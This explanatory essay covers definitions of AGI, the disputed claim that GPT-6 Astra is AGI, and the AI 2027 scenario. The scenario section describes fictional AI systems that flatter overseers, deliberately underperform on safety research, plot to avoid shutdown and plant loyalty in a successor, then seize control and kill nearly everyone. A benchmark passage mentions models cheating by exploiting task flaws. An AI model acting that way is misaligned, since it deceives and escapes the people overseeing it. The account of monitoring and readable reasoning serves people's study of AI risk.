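# What artificial general intelligence could look like, and what it might be able to do

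## What AGI means and what a scenario is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot write a letter. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein better than the world's top scientists, but it does nothing else. An AGI could draft a contract, find the fault in a piece of software and then plan an experiment, moving between tasks roughly as an educated person does.

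People agree on little beyond that rough idea. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article about military technologies, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001 with a looser meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The meaning has kept changing since. The science journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), points out that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, which many people now conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. By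 some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. No test can settle the matter, because researchers have proposed many but none is generally accepted, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Economic value, levels of performance, mental abilities

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is practical because it offers a possible measure, economic value, and nobody has to decide whether a machine really thinks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, see two weaknesses. Some abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. And a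 system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so on a strict reading a legal ban could stop a fully capable machine from ever being AGI. Profit is an even worse measure. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone also earns billions without being generally intelligent.

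Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer to grade systems on both breadth and depth. Breadth is either narrow or general, and depth has five levels above "No AI". From the second level up, they compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
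|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
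| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on a few. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" matches most earlier definitions best, and they put OpenAI's labour-replacing systems two levels higher, at "Exceptional". A system doesn't need physical skills to count as general, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It qualifies for a level by demonstrating the required abilities, whether or not anyone deploys it.

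Morris and colleagues do not provide a test for the scheme, leaving open which tasks belong in the set and what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that dividing systems into narrow and general is too coarse and propose five grades of generality instead.

In this framework, autonomy has its own scale, separate from capability. The separation matters later because much of the worry about AGI concerns what it would do unsupervised. The scale runs from 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require them. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and consult it only when a doctor asks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same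 point by holding the model and its tools fixed and changing only the user's role. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a brilliant system that acts only on request might not qualify.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from psychology. For them a machine counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad, and at least as strong, as those of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results by working out which scores rise and fall together. It yields ten areas:

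- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each area counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor, GPT-5, at 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage.

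Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on an existing set of abilities, so nobody can change the set after seeing where a favoured system does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with this advantage but notes that it leaves out autonomous action and does not state whether answering prompts is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many. They also stress that the score concerns human-level ability and does not directly predict how many jobs a system could automate.

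### One imagined system under each definition

Suppose an AI system proves theorems and writes software better than 99 in 100 professionals, and does other desk work about as well as a typical professional if the whole brief fits into its input. But it cannot learn on the job, because it retains nothing from one task to the next. It could not build up the knowledge that a new accountant gains in a few months, such as how the firm likes its reports and which client always pays late.

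Whether the system is AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on how much paid work employers can divide into self-contained jobs with a written brief. If they can do this with most of it, the system may well outperform people at most paid work and so qualify. It would not qualify if most valuable work depends on experience that nobody has written down. Mathematics and code alone would not be enough in either case, because they make up too small a share of paid work.

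On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the same system is "Exceptional" at two narrow skills. Its average desk work would suggest "Competent AGI", but it can't acquire new skills and keep them, which seems to disqualify it. It is unclear how strictly to apply this requirement. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT among the general systems in 2023, at the lowest level, even though Hendrycks and colleagues later judged that GPT-4, one of the models behind it, had no lasting memory. So the imagined system is probably an "Emerging AGI" despite its two exceptional skills, unless learning within a single task counts as learning a skill.

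The psychological score gives the most precise answer and perhaps the oddest one. Mathematics earns at most 10 points, and programming earns none directly because it is not one of the ten areas. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage, where it scores zero, would total 90%, which is short of AGI. In one sample item for memory storage, the system must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case and warn that the high total would conceal a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, goes further and objects to adding up the points at all, because on a flat checklist points for speed can make up for having no memory.

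All three verdicts rest on the same facts about the machine, so a dispute over whether it "is AGI" would be partly about words. A more useful question is what the machine could do once somebody put it to work.

Answering that question requires a few more terms. A model on its own turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. The software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions is its harness. Changing the harness can greatly change a result. AGI Society cites a test in unfamiliar puzzle environments on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A harness that kept good notes might hide much of the imagined system's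 forgetfulness too, although Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds work on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances at once, but in the imagined case no instance would retain anything that it or the others had worked out. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Morris and colleagues list it among the risks of full autonomy and expect the most serious concerns at the two highest levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them.

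### A capability, its use and its effects

Even people who share a definition can talk past each other about what AGI's "arrival" would be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, separate three stages. At the first, a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. At the next, firms and public bodies have built it into products and everyday work. Only at the last does it measurably change productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. (Language models drafted most of the study's prose, as Sarma and colleagues disclose, and the human team checked facts and citations. It is a synthesis of other people's findings and contains no new measurements.)

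The gaps between the stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help firms adopt it, for example by rewriting their old software to work with it. Sarma and colleagues therefore keep the three stages but warn against assuming that the delays between them will be as long as they were in the past.

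This distinction explains why some forecasts only appear to conflict. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The distinction also affects when governments should act. If a model can help to design a dangerous pathogen, the danger begins at the first stage, before any product launch. Retraining programmes can respond to changes in the labour market, provided that somebody has already set up the systems to run them.

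The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, which takes time after the capability exists, and elsewhere they attribute it to how the question was framed. The framing explanation deserves weight, because a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, and a gap of 69 years seems too wide to reflect one consistent picture of the future.

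These answers also predate the systems of 2026, as do those from the survey a year earlier, which put the two dates at 2060 and 2164. In early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, expected AGI in about 2033. Their date is earlier partly because they had seen more recent progress, and partly, again, because of the definition of AGI. The site has to use criteria that someone can check, and its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do.

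### Why planners use scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, normally with a probability or a range, such as "a 50% chance by 2047". It can eventually be judged against events. A scenario is a structured, internally consistent account of one possible future, and its author need not think it likely. It should be judged by whether each step could follow from the one before and whether it reveals a problem worth preparing for.

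It is easy to confuse the two because a detailed story feels more believable than a bare one, even though it is less probable. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). The scenario is therefore unlikely to happen exactly as written, but it is still worth considering because many similar stories with different details may lead to the same problem.

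Planners use scenarios when they cannot agree on probabilities, and they are unlikely to agree on them for AGI. AGI has not arrived under any generally accepted definition, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, cited by Sarma and colleagues, could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. Defence ministries have long planned without agreed probabilities. They prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is, because it is plausible, would have grave consequences and would demand preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts in the same way. They observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given measure would raise or lower that chance. Working through several futures can at least show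 which measures help in most of them, such as technical expertise inside government, and which help only if AGI comes soon.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that grand promises about an undefined future keep attracting money and belief because nobody can check them in the present. Because the scenario method allows so much freedom, a scenario with no dates or intermediate steps is open to the same criticism. An author can avoid this by naming events that would count for or against the scenario along the way. Sarma and colleagues write that anyone who assumes AGI is far off should revise that assumption if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if more than half of AI research is automated.

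## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is already AGI

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate ordinary computer software, and within days two prominent executives suggested that it was AGI. If they are right, AGI is a system with very uneven abilities, because GPT-6 Astra does better than nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work and worse than a new employee at others.

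### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a hedged version of the claim. He ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, Astra, or the next one, but he didn't specify which.

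Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman tied the "AGI era" to computer use. Earlier agents could use a program only if somebody had written a special connection to it. A system that uses a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any software that a person can.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. This was his second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived,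 and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society pointed out that week. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he said it was "sort of" here. A commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, and there is a good deal of public evidence about what Astra can do.

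### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman publicised GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 in particular. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which studies the gap between current AI and AGI. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal. They have to try things, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games. The games need no specialist knowledge, so a high score should reflect learning on the spot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

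ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. A model plays each game through a long series of requests, and in the standard harness it carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when a conversation gets too long. Astra reached 99.9% in this harness.

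The difference seems to come mostly from memory. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts. With this set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this result and corrects TNW's own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people made the same comparison, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

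It isn't obvious which score should count. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July for preserving the reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, while Sol cleared all six in OpenAI's. The complaint is fair, since a person playing a game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness too, and deciding what to write down is part of most intellectual work. The higher score is the better guide to what a customer could do with Astra, while the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

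ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median among people who completed it, drawn from a test of about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines at these games. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

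### Mathematics, exams and office work

OpenAI itself measured Astra's other headline results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives each score at whichever reasoning effort did best, so these are favourable figures.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best model from another company in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
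| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit | Operate desktop software | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
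| AutomationBench | Automate work processes | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra's results are uneven. It has solved nearly all of a set of problems that would defeat almost every mathematician, yet it scores below half on automating work processes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the broadest academic test in the table, it scores below three models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Its 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not the share of tasks that Astra completed, and the set excludes every task that needs the internet.

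OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the company has a test for, called GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, so the claim that Astra is AGI came without the evidence most relevant to OpenAI's own definition.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, a new internal version of the missing test. These gains do not show how either model compares with a person.

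Time horizons once offered a simpler summary of how much work an agent can do unaided. METR, a research organisation, estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of skilled work) if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if it counts as success. Cheating here means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because a model that cheated might or might not have managed the task honestly.

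The range is so wide that people who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is years away can cite the same experiment. Even if everyone agreed on a number, it would measure only self-contained tasks at a 50% success rate. It would provide little evidence about performance in a job where this month's work depends on lessons from last month.

### Tests of generality

AGI Society looked instead for breadth. On 10 September it compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which concerns the jobs people do for pay. Few of these tests have been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and other proposed components of general intelligence had not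 been tested directly on Astra.

The Society also points out that a claim about Astra needs evidence from Astra itself, rather than from everything AI achieved in a given month. Within days of the two statements, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

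Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a test. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had drawn up ten tasks as part of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film or learning a new video game within a few hours. Others require professional skills, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. The hardest are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

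Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that it would do well on the video game, and its work on formal proofs is relevant to another of the ten tasks, translating written proofs into a form that software can check. Writing looks like a much bigger obstacle. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still found AI systems "remarkably bad" at it. If he is right, current systems fail on both the books and the screenplays, and would have to pass all eight of the other tasks, including the Nobel-level discovery.

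That may be too much to ask of AGI. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, which seems right for the prize-winning ones. Hardly any well-educated adults could do them, so failing them doesn't show that a machine is less capable than an ordinary person. Failing on the film or the legal brief would be better evidence that a system isn't AGI.

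The psychological profile that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed avoids this problem because its standard is a well-educated adult. But it has no published score for Astra, and its newest is still the 57% for GPT-5.

### The case that AGI has arrived

The best argument for Brockman and Huang's conclusion applies to large language models in general, not just Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay. He told Musser that predicting the next word is a special kind of task because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. People can ask a model that has learned to do this for any kind of task, and the model can use other software where it is weak. On this view, systems have become more capable since 2023, but they were general from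 the start.

A comment in *Nature* in early 2026 similarly argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human being has either. This is a serious objection to treating each new failure as proof that a system isn't AGI. People with excellent judgement make arithmetic mistakes, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Forrester argues that people keep moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. In August 2025, a year before Astra, it published its own criteria, which require three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It finds that Astra clearly builds tools, learns but only within a single session, and collaborates weakly. It therefore calls Astra AGI at the lowest of four stages, "competent".

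Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, but they are lenient. The first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which a system could do without being general in the ordinary sense. Also, Astra built its tools in a special set-up where ARC Prize let it run its own code, not in the runs that produced the two headline scores.

There is a good case that Astra is general, in the sense that it can attempt almost any task given to it in words or on a screen. To say that it performs at human level on most of those tasks is a stronger claim.

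### The abilities still missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed what he thought was missing in an interview in April 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises his list:

- continual learning, because a model does not update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new
- memory, because it loses track of information over long conversations and tasks
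- reasoning, because it can solve hard mathematics and still make basic logical mistakes
- consistency from one attempt to the next

The list predates Astra, and at least one of the gaps has narrowed. Memory within a single project is much better than it was in April. Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of finding the right one of several similar passages in an extremely long text, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also keep notes during a long programming project and search its earlier work, although this feature was experimental at launch.

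Continual learning is harder to judge, and it is probably the crux. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people, but as Forrester puts it, "the learning dies with the run". Brockman thinks this matters less than it seems. In the Stratechery interview, he said that whether a system stores what it learns in the model itself or in a written scratchpad is a detail, so long as it adapts to its user as one would expect. He added that writing things down had worked far better than anyone at OpenAI would have guessed two years earlier.

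Brockman may be right about many jobs, but ARC-AGI-3 gives some reason for doubt. Notes preserve only what their writer thought to record, and in the standard harness, where Astra had to rely on its own notes, it lost more than a third of the available score. Brockman also said that written instructions OpenAI staff had painstakingly built up for earlier models now make Astra perform worse. Building expertise evidently takes more than adding notes, since somebody also has to work out which ones to discard.

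GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of questions that a model must answer from real spreadsheets and reports, are direct evidence of how consistent it is. OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62), though the average would be lower if some were much harder than others. At 91% accuracy per step, a model would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 15% of the time, unless somebody caught the errors along the way.

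The newest models can also miss flaws in their own work, a weakness that is not on Hassabis's list. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and calls the model "almost" AGI. He asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and thinks the result would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not found any of them itself.

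Mollick's other experiments had similar results. The model chose a research question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper that he rates above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, which it failed to do. When he told it to start a business, it produced a plausible plan, but he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business. In these cases, the model largely lacked judgement about when work is good enough and what to leave out, which current benchmarks hardly measure.

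A more intelligent model is not automatically more useful. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *AI #197* in December that GPT-6.2 Astra was smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but he uses these systems constantly and doesn't sell a model of his own.

Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the people best placed to judge whether AGI has arrived, both still treat it as a future event. Hassabis now expects it in 2028 or 2029, although he admits that he chose some of his urgent language to get governments to pay attention. Legg, who helped to popularise the term, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. The change followed a run of AI-assisted results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

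## AI 2027: AGI that automates AI research

An AI system with large gaps in its abilities could still change the world quickly if it were good enough at one job, AI research. It would help build a better system, which would do the next round of research faster. AI 2027 is a scenario built on this idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls it the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

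The year in the title has caused some confusion. 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the one they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The two are consistent because a forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still put most of the total after it. Lifland's median was 2030 for an AI that outperforms every programmer, the milestone that starts the rapid part of the story.

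### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments to run, but leaves out the gains from adding computing power ("compute"), which the authors think account for about half of AI progress.

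| System | Date in the story | Ability in AI research | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Fast at well-specified coding problems | Not stated | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | Thousands | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better than any human coder | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4, rising to 10 by June |
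| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human researcher | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50, later 70 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human researcher | 400,000 | Not stated |

Agent-1 has roughly the uneven abilities of a real system from 2026. It knows more facts than any person but cannot beat a video game it has never played, a task at which GPT-6 Astra now does better than most people. Unlike Astra, Agent-2 never really stops learning, because OpenBrain retrains it every day on new data. Its weakness is "research taste", the judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, where it matches only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Chinese spies steal a copy of Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps the Chinese company DeepCent close behind OpenBrain.

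Two inventions turn Agent-2 into Agent-3. AI 2027 calls one of them "neuralese". Today's models reason by writing text and reading it back, and each word or word fragment carries fewer than 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal state, thousands of numbers at a time, directly back into itself. This could carry over 1,000 times more information, but people can't read it.

The other invention is a training cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses far more computing power than usual on a problem, by letting the model reason for longer or running many copies of it, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality with less computing power, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go in a similar way. Research often lacks the clear winner that a game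 of Go has, so the story needs models that have become good at judging less clear-cut work.

By June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. When researchers suggest an idea, they often learn that the AI tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The public therefore gets AGI as a by-product of internal research, four months after the company automated coding. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point because AI has also created jobs.

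### One vote, two endings

OpenBrain trains its systems to follow the "Spec", a written set of goals and rules. But the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area it can't distinguish an honest claim from one that only looks honest. As a result, Agent-3 learns to please its overseers. Agent-4, unlike Agent-3, plots against them. Its copies collectively aim to continue their research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and they plan to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

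Agent-3, which monitors its successor, Agent-4, finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing some safety research badly. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, its performance on that research improves. A whistleblower gives the evidence to the press. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

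In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 gains officials' trust through excellent advice and extremely skilled but otherwise ordinary lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that it can persuade anyone of anything. Agent-5 then manages a rapidly growing economy of robot factories. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a single new system, but the new system actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030, the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

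In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. It first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't plot without being noticed, and researchers can see how each change in training affects its aims. It multiplies the pace of progress by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By January 2028 the researchers have a successor, Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and humans remain in control.

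The endings differ mainly in whether people can read what the AI is thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might never use neuralese, and they say their story would be considerably more optimistic if the first systems to automate AI research reasoned honestly in English.

The slowdown needs a lot of luck. Questioning has to expose the lies, and a new training method has to work within a few months. This ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, and AI 2027 doesn't recommend it as a plan. It delays superintelligence by only four months. It also leaves a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, after the president has forced rival companies to sell their computing power to OpenBrain. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, proposed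 a very different slowdown. Axios reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story is based on a numerical forecast of the take-off, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) identify four milestones in this period. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much the AI available at each stage would speed up the work.

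| Milestone | Human research time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Date in the race ending | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | December 2027 | April 2028 |

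A superhuman coder does the programming involved in AI research as well as an AI company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

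A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher, measured in doublings. For example, if the best researcher's work were worth eight times the median researcher's (three doublings), the AI's would be worth 64 times the best researcher's (six doublings). Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best humans in every intellectual field.

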